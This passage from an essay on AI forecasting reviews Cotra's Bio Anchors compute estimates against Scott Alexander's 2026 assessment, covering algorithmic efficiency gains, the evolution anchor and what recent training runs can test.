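Models from the end of 2026 can do far more than Cotra's jellyfish. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on those flaws without human help. In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

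The developers haven't published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. But even if Fable 5.2 used ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra, the total would still be thirteen orders of magnitude less than 10^41 FLOP.

### Alexander's review of the forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. He thought she had been right that progress would come mainly from more computation, but wrong about the date. Her original median was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. By 2026, most estimates in the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

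The evolution anchor contributed little to this error. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast that uses only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same answer. The average exponents calculated above agree with this finding.

He gives the evolution figure as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's estimate from energy, while Cotra's report gives 10^41. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since it would raise the average by less than half an order of magnitude. He also endorses the assumption that all animals except nematodes are negligible, which the measured counts don't support, because the nematodes' share is about a fifth.

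Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Cotra expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, though she said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model. According to Epoch AI's later data, the yearly improvement was 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year. Her main source had measured how quickly researchers reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements remained to be made.

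Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computation available for training, which combines hardware and algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Alexander puts the gap to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes nearly 22 years to close at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. Removing the evolution anchor, by comparison, lowers the average requirement by 0.8 orders of magnitude, which saves about a year and a half at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one.

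The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's forecast mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing, would continue. If it continues for long enough, there will be enough computation even to simulate all of animal evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. That reply is reasonable for the anchors that require less computation. The complaint is stronger for the evolution anchor, because at current efficiency 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in thousands of years.

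### What the training runs can test

Cotra's hypotheses are about how much computation AI would need with the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them directly with a run from 2026 is slightly unfair. If training became three times as efficient every year, one FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 700 in 2020, and GPT-6 Astra's training would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is between the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon one, and eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, compared with fourteen before the adjustment.

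Runs of this size can show whether 10^41 FLOP is needed. If a model trained with 10^28 FLOP had an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution, the evolution hypothesis would be false, and 10^28 FLOP would be a better ceiling than any estimate derived from animals, even if rerunning evolution took 10^60 FLOP. No model has yet had an effect that large, so the evidence comes from individual abilities, and its strength depends on how much of general intelligence those abilities make up.

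The same runs can also count against the lowest estimates. In 2020, Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, because companies could have afforded such runs and nobody had produced transformative AI. The largest runs have now reached the top of that range. A new model's effects on the economy take time to appear, so it is too early to rule out everything below 10^27 on the same grounds.

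These results can't show how much computation it would take to find intelligence from scratch. Language models start from human writing and from networks that people designed, so GPT-6 Astra would perform the same whether human intelligence had evolved easily or only through extraordinary luck. To measure the computation needed for a search from scratch, researchers would have to train systems without human data and see how their abilities grew as computation increased. Gupta and colleagues came closer to such a test with simulated animals that evolved their own bodies and learned to control them from scratch, but each run took less than a billionth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.
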